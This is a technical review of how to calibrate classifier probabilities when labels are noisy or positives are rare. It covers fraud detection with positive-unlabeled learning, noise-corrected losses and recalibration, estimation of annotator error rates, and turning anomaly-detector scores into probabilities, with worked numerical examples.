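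Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes*, derive bounds on b when the condition holds only roughly. If the riskiest cases have a true probability of at least 1−δ, then b lies between the highest score and the highest score divided by 1−δ. In the example above, the highest score is 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09, so an analyst who knows nothing about δ can say only that b is between 9% and 100%.

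Bourazas and colleagues also simulated 400 firms, 45 of them fraudulent. Only 30 of the frauds were labelled, so the true miss rate was one third. Over 100 datasets, their model's average estimate of the miss rate was 0.187, and its 80% intervals contained the true value less than half the time. It estimated about 7 hidden frauds when there were 15. Allowing for missed frauds changed AUROC by at most 0.001, as expected from theory, and slightly lowered log loss, from 0.191 to 0.184 for the full model. They report much larger improvements on the hidden frauds alone but, as they note, scores computed only on true positives favour methods that predict higher probabilities of fraud.

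They then applied the model to Greek energy firms. Tax inspectors had already revisited two of its six highest-ranked firms and found both noncompliant. That is encouraging for the ranking, but it can't show whether the probabilities are right.

### When errors depend on the case

The evidence on fraud is against the assumption that labels are wrong at random. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 years of records on companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Regulators uncovered only 30% of the frauds in the year they happened. On the main market, half went undetected for at least two years. If 10% of companies with a given profile commit fraud, about 3% would therefore be labelled as fraudulent in the newest year's records, and considerably more in old ones. A model that uses the year as a predictor would estimate that fraud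 is declining, because recent frauds have had less time to be detected.

Wang and colleagues found that 2.2% of the frauds took more than eight years to surface, and they treat non-fraud records older than that as clean. The 2.2% includes only frauds that regulators eventually found, so the real share that stays hidden that long must be higher. Their test set also drops recent non-fraud records, which raises the share of frauds. The higher share doesn't affect AUROC, the measure they report, but it would distort a calibration check.

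Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) show in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that the formula a + (b − a)q still holds for each case when a and b vary from case to case. They prove that the ranking stays the same under certain conditions, mainly that errors become more common as the true probability approaches one half. Bekker and Davis show that the ranking also stays the same under a similar assumption, that positives are less likely to get a label the more they look like negatives.

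Dividing by a single constant can't correct the probabilities if the share of frauds that the bank detects varies with risk. Suppose the bank learns of 80% of the frauds among payments with a 50% risk, but only 20% of those among payments with a 2% risk. A model calibrated to the bank's labels would give these payments probabilities of 40% and 0.4%. Dividing both by 0.8 restores the 50% but turns the 2% into 0.5%, so the bank could approve payments that it should check.

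The ranking fails when errors depend on something other than risk. Bekker and Davis mention that whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on income as well as on symptoms. If poorer patients with a 10% risk get a diagnosis 30% of the time, and richer patients with a 5% risk get one 80% of the time, the records show 3% and 4%. A model trained on them would send the wrong group for tests first. False positives can do the same. Menon and colleagues show that if a case's label flips with probability f whatever its true class, a cutoff t on the true probability becomes

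t + f(1 − 2t)

on the noisy one. Only a cutoff of one half stays put. With t at 2%, the noisy cutoff is 3.0% for payments with a 1% flip rate and 6.8% for those with a 5% flip rate, so the bank can't use one cutoff for both.

In the simulations by Bourazas and colleagues, the model that used only the firms' own figures ranked hidden frauds above honest firms with an AUROC of 0.76 when frauds went unrecorded at random. The AUROC fell to 0.58, little better than chance, when the least suspicious frauds were the most likely to go unrecorded. Adding data on links between firms raised it to 0.72, because the links provided evidence that had not influenced which frauds were labelled.

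An analyst can test for random labelling to some extent. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) uses the fact that, under random labelling, labelled positives have the same feature distribution as all positives. The test must first estimate which unlabelled cases are positive. If the event is rare and hard to predict, that estimate is likely to be poor, so passing the test is weak evidence that labelling was random. In *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026) remark that few positive-unlabelled methods deal with imbalance or with positives that resemble negatives.

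### Networks that memorise wrong labels

The formula describes a model that averages over many similar cases. A flexible network may instead learn each training label individually. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites experiments in which deep networks reached nearly perfect training accuracy even when a substantial share of the labels were random.

*Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) analyses confidence in an idealised case where the training data contain every possible input once, each with one noisy label. A network that memorises those labels gives the recorded class of every input a probability of 1, so its ECE equals one minus its accuracy.

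At the error rates used earlier and a 1% base rate, this network would have an accuracy of 98.9% and an ECE of only 1.1%. But of every 10,000 cases, 189 would get an event probability of 1, and 99 of those would be negatives. In a balanced dataset with the same error rates, 99% of the cases given a probability of 1 would be positives.

Real networks train on only a sample of the possible inputs, and memorised labels only partly affect their predictions for new cases. Lyu and colleagues described how a classifier fits hard training cases through their accidental details, which suggests how this effect arises. If such a case is an honest payment wrongly labelled as fraud, new payments that share those details may get a high fraud probability. A small logistic regression can't single out individual payments, so the same wrong label slightly raises the predicted fraud risk of all ordinary payments.

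### Rare case or wrong label?

People looking for label errors will naturally check the cases where the label disagrees with the model. When the event is rare, these cases also include real positives. For example, a fraud that looks like an ordinary payment and an ordinary payment mislabeled as fraud both have a positive label and a low predicted probability. If that probability is 2%, both have a log loss of 3.9.

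Bayes' rule shows how far the label can be trusted. For a case with true probability q, a positive label is right with probability

bq / (a + (b − a)q).

When a is 1% and b is 90%, the last column of this section's table gives the results, with the case's own risk in place of the base rate. So a developer is usually justified in suspecting a positive label on a low-risk case. However, deleting all such cases also removes real frauds of the kind the model has not yet learned to recognise.

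A filter that removes the cases with the highest loss can remove every case labeled positive. When the model gives every case a probability below 50%, any positive label has a higher loss than any negative one. In the example with 189 positive labels among 10,000 cases, removing the 2% of cases with the highest loss would remove all 189.

The usual remedies for imbalance magnify the errors. Suppose the developer weights the 189 positive labels so that together they count as much as the rest. A case with a true probability of 0.1% then gets a predicted probability of 36%, compared with 9% if the same data were balanced with correct labels. Focal loss has a similar weakness because it emphasises hard cases, which include the mislabelled ones.

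Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, tested whether calibration helps to separate rare cases from wrong labels. They studied four detectors of label errors, each of which trains a model on the noisy data and gives every label a trust score, such as one based on the model's loss or its average confidence in that label. The calibrated version first adjusts the model's outputs with isotonic regression or Platt scaling on held-out cases. The developer then removes the least trusted cases and trains a final classifier on the rest.

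The 19 datasets contained tables and texts labeled by simple rules, such as "a review that contains the word *pleasant* is positive". Between 3% and 50% of the labels were wrong. As the filter removed more cases, uncalibrated detectors discarded minority examples faster than the data as a whole, while calibrated detectors discarded both at about the same rate.

In a collection of text messages, about 10% of them spam, the five labels that one uncalibrated detector rated most likely to be wrong were all "spam", and three of them were correct. After calibration, four of the five most suspect labels were "legitimate", and two of those messages were spam that the rules had missed. Calibrating with isotonic regression lowered the final classifier's test loss on 12 to 15 of the 19 datasets, depending on the detector, and raised it on 1 to 4. On the text messages, though, calibrating this detector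 left the test loss at 0.13.

The lower test loss is better evidence of success than the equal removal rates, because how evenly a filter should treat the classes depends on their label error rates. In the example with a 1% base rate, 52% of the positive labels are wrong but only 0.1% of the negative ones, so a good filter should remove a much larger share of the positive labels.

These results come from calibrating on held-out cases with correct labels. When Chibane and colleagues calibrated on labels as noisy as the training labels, the results scattered evenly around those of the uncalibrated detectors. That means no gain on average, although they describe calibration as beneficial whatever the noise in the calibration set. They also found that a few dozen calibration cases were enough to help and that the benefit levelled off in the hundreds, but most of their datasets were much less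 imbalanced than fraud data. At a 1% base rate, a hundred correctly labelled cases would include about one positive.

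## How can confidence be corrected when the labels are wrong?

Anyone who knows the labeller's false-positive rate a and detection rate b can undo class-conditional noise and recover a case's true probability q:

q = (noisy probability − a) / (b − a).

Developers can use this inversion during training, when checking calibration, or when recalibrating. For a rare event, the result depends heavily on *a*, because the true probability may be smaller than the error in the estimate of *a*.

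### Correcting the training loss

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, applied the inversion to the loss. Let A be the recorded label, 1 or 0, and replace it with

U = (A − a) / (b − a).

Among true negatives, A averages a, so U averages 0. Among true positives, A averages b, so U averages 1. Because log loss is linear in the label, −U log p − (1−U) log(1−p) has the same expected value as log loss on the true labels, which makes it an unbiased loss.

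At the error rates used earlier, a = 1% and b = 90%, a positive label becomes 1.112 and a negative one −0.011. The loss on a negative label is then 0.011 log p − 1.011 log(1−p), which falls without limit as p approaches zero. In a large group of similar cases the positive labels prevent this, but a network that can fit each training case separately can keep lowering its loss indefinitely. Hanada and Futami use the same loss to fit recalibration maps and restrict the maps' parameters for this reason.

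Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2017), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, worked with many classes and a noise matrix, which gives the probability that a case of class i gets the label j. Backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of this matrix, and with two classes it is the unbiased loss above. Forward correction multiplies the network's probabilities by the matrix instead. With two classes, the developer trains with ordinary log loss on

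p′ = a + (b − a)p

and uses p itself afterwards. Log loss is proper, so training drives p′ towards the noisy probability and p towards the true one, and the loss can't fall below zero.

Forward correction also changes how much a single label affects training. Suppose the model gives a case a probability of 0.1% and the label is positive. Ordinary log loss pulls the prediction towards 100%, while the forward-corrected loss pulls it towards 8%, the chance that such a label is right. Neither correction prevents memorisation. If an input occurs only once, with a positive label, the forward-corrected loss for that input is still lowest at p = 1.

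Penso's thesis lists several later approaches, including giving suspect cases less weight, training only on cases whose labels look reliable, and designing losses that wrong labels affect less. Other approaches estimate the noise matrix, which the corrections above need. Some of these estimates assume there are anchor points, which are cases certain to belong to a class. The same assumption made Elkan and Noto's estimate fail for a hard-to-predict event. A method by Li and colleagues avoids this assumption by learning the matrix as an extra layer on the network, with a penalty on the logarithm of the matrix's determinant. The developer removes the layer after training.

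With two classes the determinant is b − a, so the penalty favours the narrowest range from a to b that still fits the labels. Suppose no payment has a true fraud risk above 30%. The noisy probabilities then run from 1% to about 28%, and nothing in the labels shows that b is 90%. The method also requires b to be at least 50%, so its estimate of b would tend to settle near 50%, and payments with a true risk of 30% would get a probability of about 54%. Penso knows of no method that estimates the matrix reliably from unbalanced data.

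### Correcting a temperature

Penso, Frenkel and Goldberger published a way to correct the calibration check itself in 2024. They assume that a share ε of labels is wrong and that the errors fall evenly on the other k − 1 classes. If the network's true accuracy in a bin is A, its accuracy according to the labels is about

(1−ε)A + [ε/(k−1)](1−A).

Solving for A gives the bin's true accuracy, and the developer picks the temperature that brings average confidence closest to it. The developer needs to know only the average error rate in each bin, not which labels are wrong.

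One network had an ECE of 3.5% on photographs of skin lesions before any adjustment. Temperature scaling with 20% of the calibration labels wrong raised it to 18.8%, because the wrong labels made the network look less accurate than it was and the fitted temperature lowered its confidence too far. Temperature scaling corrected for the label noise gave an ECE of 3.0%, compared with 2.0% for scaling on clean labels.

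In that test the developers knew ε. In a harder one, they trained on noisy labels too and estimated the noise matrix with Li and colleagues' method. The ECEs on a large collection of chest X-rays, where more than 60% of the images show no disease, were:

| Wrong labels | Noisy labels, no correction | Corrected, estimated matrix | Corrected, true matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.9% | 12.8% | 4.3% |
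| 10% | 6.8% | 9.7% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 12.0% | 7.3% | 4.6% |

At the two lower noise levels, correcting with the estimated matrix was worse than not correcting. Penso attributes this to class imbalance. When he left out the images without disease, the estimated matrix beat no correction at every noise level, though it still performed much worse than the true one. Imbalance is probably not the whole explanation, since the estimated matrix worked well on the skin images, about two thirds of which show ordinary moles. Class overlap may also contribute. The network classified 90% of the skin images correctly but only 65% of the X-rays, and overlapping classes can make the determinant penalty produce a wrong matrix, as in the fraud example.

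### Corrected labels for a yes-or-no event

Hanada and Futami's method suits a detector better because it allows different error rates for positives and negatives. To check a trained model, the developer replaces each recorded label A with the corrected label U = (A − a)/(b − a), then computes the ECE using the average U in each bin instead of the observed share of positives. If several annotators labelled a case, the developer corrects each label with that annotator's error rates and averages the results, giving more weight to the more reliable annotators.

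At the usual error rates, 1.089% of payments with a true fraud risk of 0.1% get a positive label. Their average corrected label is (0.01089 − 0.01)/0.89, or 0.1%, so a model that predicts 0.1% for them no longer shows a calibration gap.

To recalibrate, the developer fits a temperature or a Platt curve to the corrected labels, or sets each bin's confidence to its average corrected label. If that average falls below 0 or above 1, the method clips it to the nearest limit.

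### Finding the error rates without true labels

One annotator's labels aren't enough to determine a and b. Hanada and Futami give an example in which scores z are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the annotator labels a case positive with probability 0.35 + 0.3z. This pattern fits two annotators equally well: one with a = 20% and b = 80%, which gives the model an ECE of 12.5%, and one with a = 10% and b = 90%, which gives an ECE of 15.6%.

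Two annotators are enough if the developer splits the cases into a low-scoring and a high-scoring group. Take two annotators who both have a = 1% and b = 90%, and let 0.5% of the low-scoring payments and 10% of the high-scoring ones be fraudulent. The developer sees only these shares:

| | Low scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|
| Each annotator says "fraud" | 1.445% | 9.900% |
| Both say "fraud" | 0.415% | 8.109% |

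If the annotators err independently, a group with fraud share μ has a both-say-fraud share of (1−μ)a² + μb². Writing x for the share marked by one annotator, this becomes

(a + b)x − ab,

a straight line in x. The two groups give two points on it. The slope is (8.109 − 0.415)/(9.900 − 1.445) = 0.91, so a + b = 0.91, and the intercept gives ab = 0.009. The only two numbers with that sum and product are 0.01 and 0.90. When the annotators have different error rates, the algebra is longer but uses the same six shares. The method fails if both groups contain the same share of fraud, because the two points then coincide.

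With three annotators, the developer doesn't need the scores. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, and the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, the base rate and two error rates for each annotator. Dawid and Skene proposed this model in 1979. The usual fitting procedure starts from a guess, computes each case's probability of being positive from its pattern of answers, re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities, and repeats. It can stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

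Both methods assume that the annotators err independently once the true class is fixed, and for a rare event even a small departure from this assumption can cause large errors. If a tenth of each annotator's false positives are shared with the other, perhaps because the same honest payments look odd to both, the two-group method estimates a as 0.90% instead of 1%. With that value, payments with a true risk of 0.1% get a corrected risk of 0.21%.

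An uncorrected majority vote of three annotators also relies on their errors being independent. With independent errors at the same rates, the vote would wrongly flag only 0.03% of negatives, and a true risk of 0.1% would appear as 0.13%. If all three annotators share a tenth of their false positives, the vote's false-positive rate is at least 0.1%, which is as large as the true risk.

### Results on tables and images

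Hanada and Futami trained six kinds of model on the original labels of four public datasets about income, credit, mortgages and health care. They then simulated two to four annotators for the held-out cases, with error rates between 2% and 30%, and estimated those rates from the simulated labels alone. The average ECEs against the original labels were:

| Dataset | Before | Bins, raw labels | Bins, corrected | Platt, corrected | Temperature, corrected |
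|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.6% | 9.2% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| CreditDefault | 8.4% | 9.1% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| HMDA | 6.4% | 11.4% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| MEPS | 10.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.1% |

Recalibrating to the raw annotations made the models worse on three of the four datasets. The corrected versions did much better, except for temperature scaling on MEPS. The test favours the method because the simulated annotators erred independently and at constant rates, as the method assumes.

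A test with labels from real people is more convincing. In CIFAR-10N, three people labelled each of 50,000 small pictures, and their mistakes may not be independent. Hanada and Futami reduced the task to animal or vehicle and took the probabilities from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The table gives the ECE computed with three different sets of labels.

| Predictions | Reference labels | Average human answer | Corrected labels |
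|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 2.13% | 2.83% | 2.44% |
| Bins fitted to raw answers | 4.35% | 0.45% | 4.70% |
| Bins fitted to corrected labels | 0.47% | 4.29% | 0.48% |

A developer who had only the human labels and treated them as correct would have picked the worst of the three. The corrected labels ranked all three correctly. However, six of the ten image categories are animals, so neither class is rare.

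### Why rare events are harder

The error in a corrected probability is roughly

[(1−q) × (error in a) + q × (error in b)] / (b − a).

When q is small, only the error in a matters. The table shows the corrected probability when a is actually 1% but the developer assumes a slightly different value.

| True probability | Assuming a = 0.9% | Assuming a = 1.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.21% | below zero |
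| 1% | 1.11% | 0.89% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

A 10% relative error in a can make a risk of 0.1% come out anywhere from zero to about 0.2%. Assuming b = 80% instead of 90% would only change the same risk to 0.11%. Estimating a to within 10% of its value takes about 100 false positives, which at a rate of 1% requires about 10,000 cases that the developer knows to be negative.

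Even when the label error rates are known exactly, false positives add noise to the corrected estimate. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth takes about 25,000 correctly labelled cases. It takes about 340,000 when the labels are noisy and the estimate is corrected for their errors, because most of the positive labels in the group are wrong and the number of wrong ones varies by chance.

The bank's 2% threshold is easier to work with, because a relative error of 10% in a, the rate at which the labeller wrongly flags honest payments, moves a 2% risk by only 0.1 percentage points. A bigger danger at this threshold is that a may vary between payments. Suppose the labeller wrongly flags 3% of the honest payments in a high-scoring group, but 1% overall. If the correction uses the overall rate, a true risk of 5% in that group would be estimated as about 7%. Hanada and Futami's bounds do not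 cover labelling errors that vary with the score.

### Letting the model judge the labels

Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *LWCAL*, propose a method that needs no error rates. It gives less weight to calibration labels that contradict the model:

1. Score the held-out cases and compute the log loss of each recorded label.
2. Find the median loss m, and the median distance s of the losses from m.
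3. Give each case the weight σ(−(loss − m)/(1.48s)), but never less than 0.05.
4. Fit isotonic regression with these weights.

They tested it with random forests on nine datasets of 150 to 2,200 cases, after flipping 10% to 40% of the training and calibration labels and leaving the test labels alone. The average ECEs were:

| Flipped labels | Forest alone | Isotonic regression | LWCal |
|---|---|---|---|
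| 10% | 0.158 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.197 | 0.151 | 0.074 |
| 30% | 0.212 | 0.188 | 0.127 |
| 40% | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.198 |
| All | 0.188 | 0.147 | 0.113 |

At 40% label noise, LWCal had worse log loss and ECE than the uncalibrated forest. When the flipped labels were mostly missed positives, its ECE was no better than that of plain isotonic regression (0.146 against 0.144), and its log loss was worse than the forest's (0.450 against 0.428). A second version of LWCal moves back towards the raw score when more than 29% of the labels contradict the model's decision at a cutoff of 0.5. This lowered the log loss to 0.410.

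The method works when a contradiction usually means a wrong label, which holds if the classes are easy to tell apart, as with handwritten digits. LWCal raised the ECE from 0.146 to 0.166 on a synthetic dataset whose predictors were mostly weak.

Rare events are mostly hard to predict, and the lowest base rate in the test was 22.5%. The perfect model in the earlier example gives 0.30 to 2% of cases and 0.002 to the rest. If every label is correct, nearly all cases are negatives at 0.002, so the median loss is tiny and s is practically zero. Each of those negatives gets a weight of 0.5, while each positive in the same group gets the minimum of 0.05. The weighted share of positives falls from 0.2% to 0.02%, so LWCal would make a correct probability ten times too low. Among the cases at 0.30, both labels get the minimum weight, so the probability stays at 0.30.

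The factor of ten comes from the limits on the weights, not the number of wrong labels. LWCal would be about right by coincidence if nine in ten positive labels among the low scores were false. Its safeguard would not help either. At a 1% base rate with the usual error rates, 1.9% of labels are positive, so a model that never exceeds 0.5 disagrees with 1.9% of labels, far below 29%, even though more than half of the positive labels are wrong.

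Liu and colleagues checked whether the method works at the expense of the smaller class, and found that its ECE on that class fell from 0.384 to 0.302. The measure appears to group cases by their class, which would give it the problem described earlier for scores split by true outcome. Even if the measure is sound, the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on an event that affects 1% of cases.

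### When only some positives are known

If the labelled positives are reliable and everything else is unlabelled, the developer can check calibration without a single confirmed negative. Kiryo, Futami and Sugiyama (2026), in *Estimating Expected Calibration Error for Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, built the first ECE estimator for such data, and on benchmark datasets it did about as well as the ordinary ECE with full labels. It rests on Bayes' rule in each bin. As Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, write it in a more general form, the gap in a bin is

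π × (share of known positives in the bin) − (sum of predictions for unlabelled cases in the bin) / (number of unlabelled cases),

where π is the base rate. The first term estimates the share of all cases that are positive and lie in the bin, and the second is the share the model predicts.

For the perfect model, the base rate is 0.796% and about 75.4% of the frauds have a score of 0.30, so the first term is 0.796% × 0.754, or 0.60%. The model gives a score of 0.30 to 2% of payments, so the second term is 0.30 × 2%, which is also 0.60%, and the gap is zero.

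The estimator takes π as given. The shares of known positives across all bins add up to one, so the estimated number of events always equals π times the number of cases. The check can therefore show whether the model spreads its risk correctly between high and low scores, but not whether its overall level is right. If the bank set π to the 3.5% that Elkan and Noto's method would give in this example, the perfect model would appear to underpredict fraud by a factor of 4.4. Futami (2026) notes on a poster that the work with Kiryo and Sugiyama also analyses the effect of a wrong base rate.

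According to *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, existing methods systematically overestimate the base rate π when their assumption about how the classes overlap fails, and the data can't show whether it has failed. The paper offers a regrouping step that reduces this bias.

*Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) points out that many methods assume the unlabelled cases are a sample of the whole population. This assumption fails when the known positives are taken out of the pool. For example, if a bank removes its 239 reported frauds from a pool of 100,000 payments, the fraud rate in the pool falls from 0.80% to 0.56%. The remedy is to put the reported frauds back before computing anything.

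*Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues, 2025) addresses known positives that are a biased sample of all positives, a problem no such step can repair. Suppose customers report 80% of the frauds that score 0.30 but only 20% of the others. Then 92% of the known frauds have high scores, compared with 75% of all frauds. Even with the correct π, the check would put the risk of the high-scoring payments at 37% and that of the rest at 0.06%, so the perfect model would seem wrong for both groups.

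### A small set of careful labels

Even when a correction for wrong labels works, correct labels can reduce calibration error considerably further. In Liu and colleagues' tests, isotonic regression on clean calibration labels had an ECE of 0.057, about half of LWCal's 0.113. That result used a full calibration set. A small random set helps little when the event is rare, because 189 payments chosen at random at a 1% base rate include about two frauds.

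The same effort is much more effective if reviewers spend it on the cases already labeled positive. In the running example, 189 of the 10,000 cases have a positive label, and a careful review would confirm the 90 real events and remove all 99 false positives. The rate a then drops to zero and no longer needs to be estimated. The noisy probability becomes 0.9q, so a true risk of 0.1% appears as 0.09% instead of 1.1%. If the review were done by a second annotator with the same error rates, whose errors were independent of the first's, only about one of the 99 false positives would remain, but nine real events would lose their positive labels.

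Missed events take more reviewing to find. The 9,811 negative labels in the example include ten missed events, and a random review of 500 would usually find none or one. Finding none in 500 is still compatible with a rate of about 0.6%, or 59 missed events. Where most events go unrecorded, as with fraud, reviewers should check a larger share of the unreported cases with high scores and weight each event they find by the inverse of its chance of selection. If they check every unreported payment in the top 2% of scores and one in 50 of the others, a fraud found among the others counts as 50. One such fraud can double the estimated risk of the low-scoring payments, so the developer needs to find several before trusting any probability in that range.

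## Can an anomaly detector give a probability without labelled anomalies?

The corrections described so far all need some recorded positives, and often there are none. Engineers won't destroy a turbine to collect failure data, and a new kind of fraud has no past cases. An unsupervised anomaly detector learns what most cases look like and scores each new case by how much it differs from them.

Different detectors' scores measure different things. *Calibrating Tabular Anomaly Detection via Optimal Transport* (Ye, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorts detectors into four families. Density methods estimate how crowded the data are around a case. Classification methods draw a boundary around the normal cases and check which side a new case falls on. Isolation methods count how few random splits it takes to separate a case from the rest. Reconstruction methods compress a case, rebuild it and measure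 the error. The paper uses "calibrating" in an unusual sense, to mean adding a term to each score to improve the ranking. The result is still not a probability.

The scales of different detectors' scores have little in common. Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues compared several detectors on one small dataset in *Interpreting and Unifying Outlier Scores*. The local outlier factor, a density ratio, is about 1 for ordinary cases and has no fixed threshold for outliers. An angle-based detector gave scores from 0 to over 80,000, with the lowest scores for the most anomalous cases.

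A common fix is to rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 by subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the range. Suppose the scores are distances that run from 0 to 10. A payment with a distance of 8 gets 0.8. If a payment with a distance of 100 then arrives, the first payment drops to 0.08, although nothing about it has changed. The most extreme case always gets 1, even in a dataset with no anomalies.

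### What the unlabelled scores leave out

Let γ be the contamination factor, the share of anomalies in the data. Let f(s) be the density of the score s among all cases and f₀(s) its density among normal ones. Normal cases contribute (1−γ)f₀(s) to f(s), so

P(anomaly | s) = 1 − (1−γ) · f₀(s)/f(s).

A histogram of unlabelled scores shows f but neither f₀ nor γ. Its long right tail might consist entirely of anomalies, or of slightly unusual normal cases. Every method of turning scores into probabilities therefore has to get f₀ and γ from another source.

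The formula also concerns anomalies rather than the event a user cares about, such as fraud. A legitimate holiday purchase abroad may be very unusual, and a careful fraud may look like an ordinary payment.

### Fitting a curve to the scores

Gao and Tan, in *Converting Output Scores from Outlier Detection Algorithms into Probability Estimates*, proposed two methods in 2006. One fits a logistic curve, σ(As + B), as Platt scaling does, but has to invent the labels:

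1. Guess A and B.
2. Label every case with As + B above zero an outlier, and the rest normal.
3. Refit A and B to these labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

The labels from step 2 switch from normal to outlier at a single score. A steeper curve always fits such labels better, so the best-fitting curve is a step from 0 to 1. The steepness of the fitted curve therefore depends on when the fitting algorithm stops or what limits it, not on how much normal and anomalous scores overlap.

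The other method assumes that the scores of normal cases follow an exponential distribution and those of outliers a Gaussian one. The algorithm estimates the parameters of both distributions and the share of outliers, then applies Bayes' rule. Suppose normal cases have a mean score of 0.05, outlier scores have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and 3% of cases are outliers. A case with a score of 0.3 then has a 60% probability of being an outlier. If only 0.3% of cases were outliers, the probability would be 13%.

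The model assumes a Gaussian curve for anomalies and an exponential one for normal cases. The Gaussian falls off faster, so the model assigns cases with very high scores to the normal class. In this example, the probability of an anomaly peaks at a score of 0.6 and then declines, and a case with a score of 1.0 gets the same 4% as one with 0.2.

Gao and Tan's argument for the Gaussian shape doesn't hold either. They consider outliers spread evenly over an interval and normal cases clustered at its centre. If the interval is wide, the distances between outliers and normal cases are also spread almost evenly, so they don't follow a Gaussian.

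Gao and Tan tested both methods on six datasets with 3% to 9% outliers. Both balanced missed outliers and false alarms better than a cutoff chosen by eye at the bend in a plot of the sorted scores. This comparison tests the probabilities only at 0.5. In a reliability plot, raw scores scaled to 0–1 bore little relation to the observed frequencies. The fitted probabilities were closer, but the gap was still large until Gao and Tan labelled 10% of the cases.

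The mixture is likely to do worse when anomalies are rarer. If 0.1% of cases are anomalous, the other 99.9% dominate the fit, and the algorithm can improve the fit more by using the Gaussian for normal cases that the exponential describes badly than for anomalies. *Class MixtureModelOutlierScaling*, which documents the version of the method in the data-mining library ELKI, notes that this version often fits the Gaussian to the normal cases.

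Kriegel and colleagues found Gao and Tan's fits unstable and too fond of values near 0 and 1. Their own method, from 2011, fits one distribution to all the scores. In the Gaussian version, a case z standard deviations above the mean gets

2Φ(z) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z, and every case below the mean gets 0. One standard deviation gives 68% and two give 95%.

The "outlier probability" restates how far out a score lies. If 100,000 honest payments have normally distributed scores, about 16,000 of them will have an outlier probability above 68%, and the average over all payments will be 25%. Strong outliers can also lower the probabilities of weaker ones, because they inflate the mean and standard deviation. Suppose normal scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so a score of 2 is ten standard deviations above the mean. If 1% of the cases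 have a score of 10, the fitted mean becomes 1.09 and the standard deviation 0.90, and the score of 2 gets an outlier probability of only 69%.

Kriegel and colleagues aimed for a clear contrast between outliers and normal cases, and don't claim good calibration. They point out that always predicting almost zero would be nearly perfectly calibrated. They measured error by the average probability of "outlier" among normal cases and of "normal" among outliers, giving the two averages equal weight. On a dataset of handwritten digits scored by nearest-neighbour distance, this error was 31% for simple 0–1 scaling, 12% for the Gaussian version, and 19% and 24% for Gao and Tan's two methods. Because the measure groups cases by their true outcome, it is lowest when every case whose true probability exceeds the base rate gets a probability of 1.

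Scaling does make the scores of different detectors comparable, so a developer can average them into one ranking.

### Assuming how many anomalies there are

In *Quantifying the Confidence of Anomaly Detectors in Their Example-Wise Predictions*, Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis accept that calibration needs labels. They instead ask whether the detector would still flag a case if it had been trained on another sample. Their method, ExCeeD, starts from an "outlier probability", which is only the share of cases with an equal or lower score. A typical payment in the middle of the ranking therefore has an outlier probability of 50%.

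The user supplies γ, and the detector flags the k = γn highest of n training scores. ExCeeD's confidence that a case is anomalous is the chance that fewer than k of n freshly drawn cases would score above it. With 1,000 training cases and γ = 1%, a case at the 99th percentile would have ten fresh cases above it on average, and the chance of fewer than ten is 46%. If the user sets γ to 2%, the confidence becomes the chance of fewer than 20, which is above 99%. In a dataset without anomalies, the top-ranked case would get a confidence of almost 100% under either setting. The confidence helps identify decisions that depend on which cases happened to be in the training sample, but it is not the chance that a machine is failing.

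Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, try to estimate γ from the unlabelled data. Their method works as follows:

1. Score every case with ten different detectors, so that each case becomes a point with ten coordinates.
2. Fit a mixture of Gaussian clusters to these points.
3. Rank the clusters from most to least extreme. Assume that each is entirely normal or entirely anomalous, and that a cluster can be anomalous only if all the more extreme ones are.
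4. Estimate how likely it is that the top one, two, three or more clusters are anomalous, and add up their shares of the data. The result is a range of values for γ with a probability for each.

In step 4, the user estimates the probability that there are no anomalies and the probability that they exceed 15% of the data. Both are 1% by default. The method then sets its internal constants so that its result matches these estimates, so with the defaults it would normally report a 99% chance of anomalies even in a dataset with none. It also caps γ at 25%.

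On 22 datasets, the estimate of γ was off by 2.6 percentage points on average, compared with 3.3 for the best of 21 simpler rules. An error of 2.6 points may be tolerable when 10% of cases are anomalous. When only 0.1% are, the same error would be 26 times γ itself, though errors may well be smaller on such data. The stated ranges for γ contained the true value about as often as they should, but with only 22 datasets, a single dataset changes that frequency by 4.5 points.

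Even an exact γ gives only the average of the probabilities. To get the probability for each score, f₀ is still missing.

### Conformal p-values

A set of cases known to be normal supplies f₀ directly, with no assumption about its shape. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, and Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, who present a software package called nonconform, describe the procedure:

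1. Split the known normal cases into a training set and a reference set.
2. Train any detector on the training set, then leave it fixed.
3. Score the n reference cases.
4. Score the new case and count the reference cases that score at least as high.
5. Compute p = (count + 1)/(n + 1).

With 999 reference cases, four of which score as high as the new payment, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

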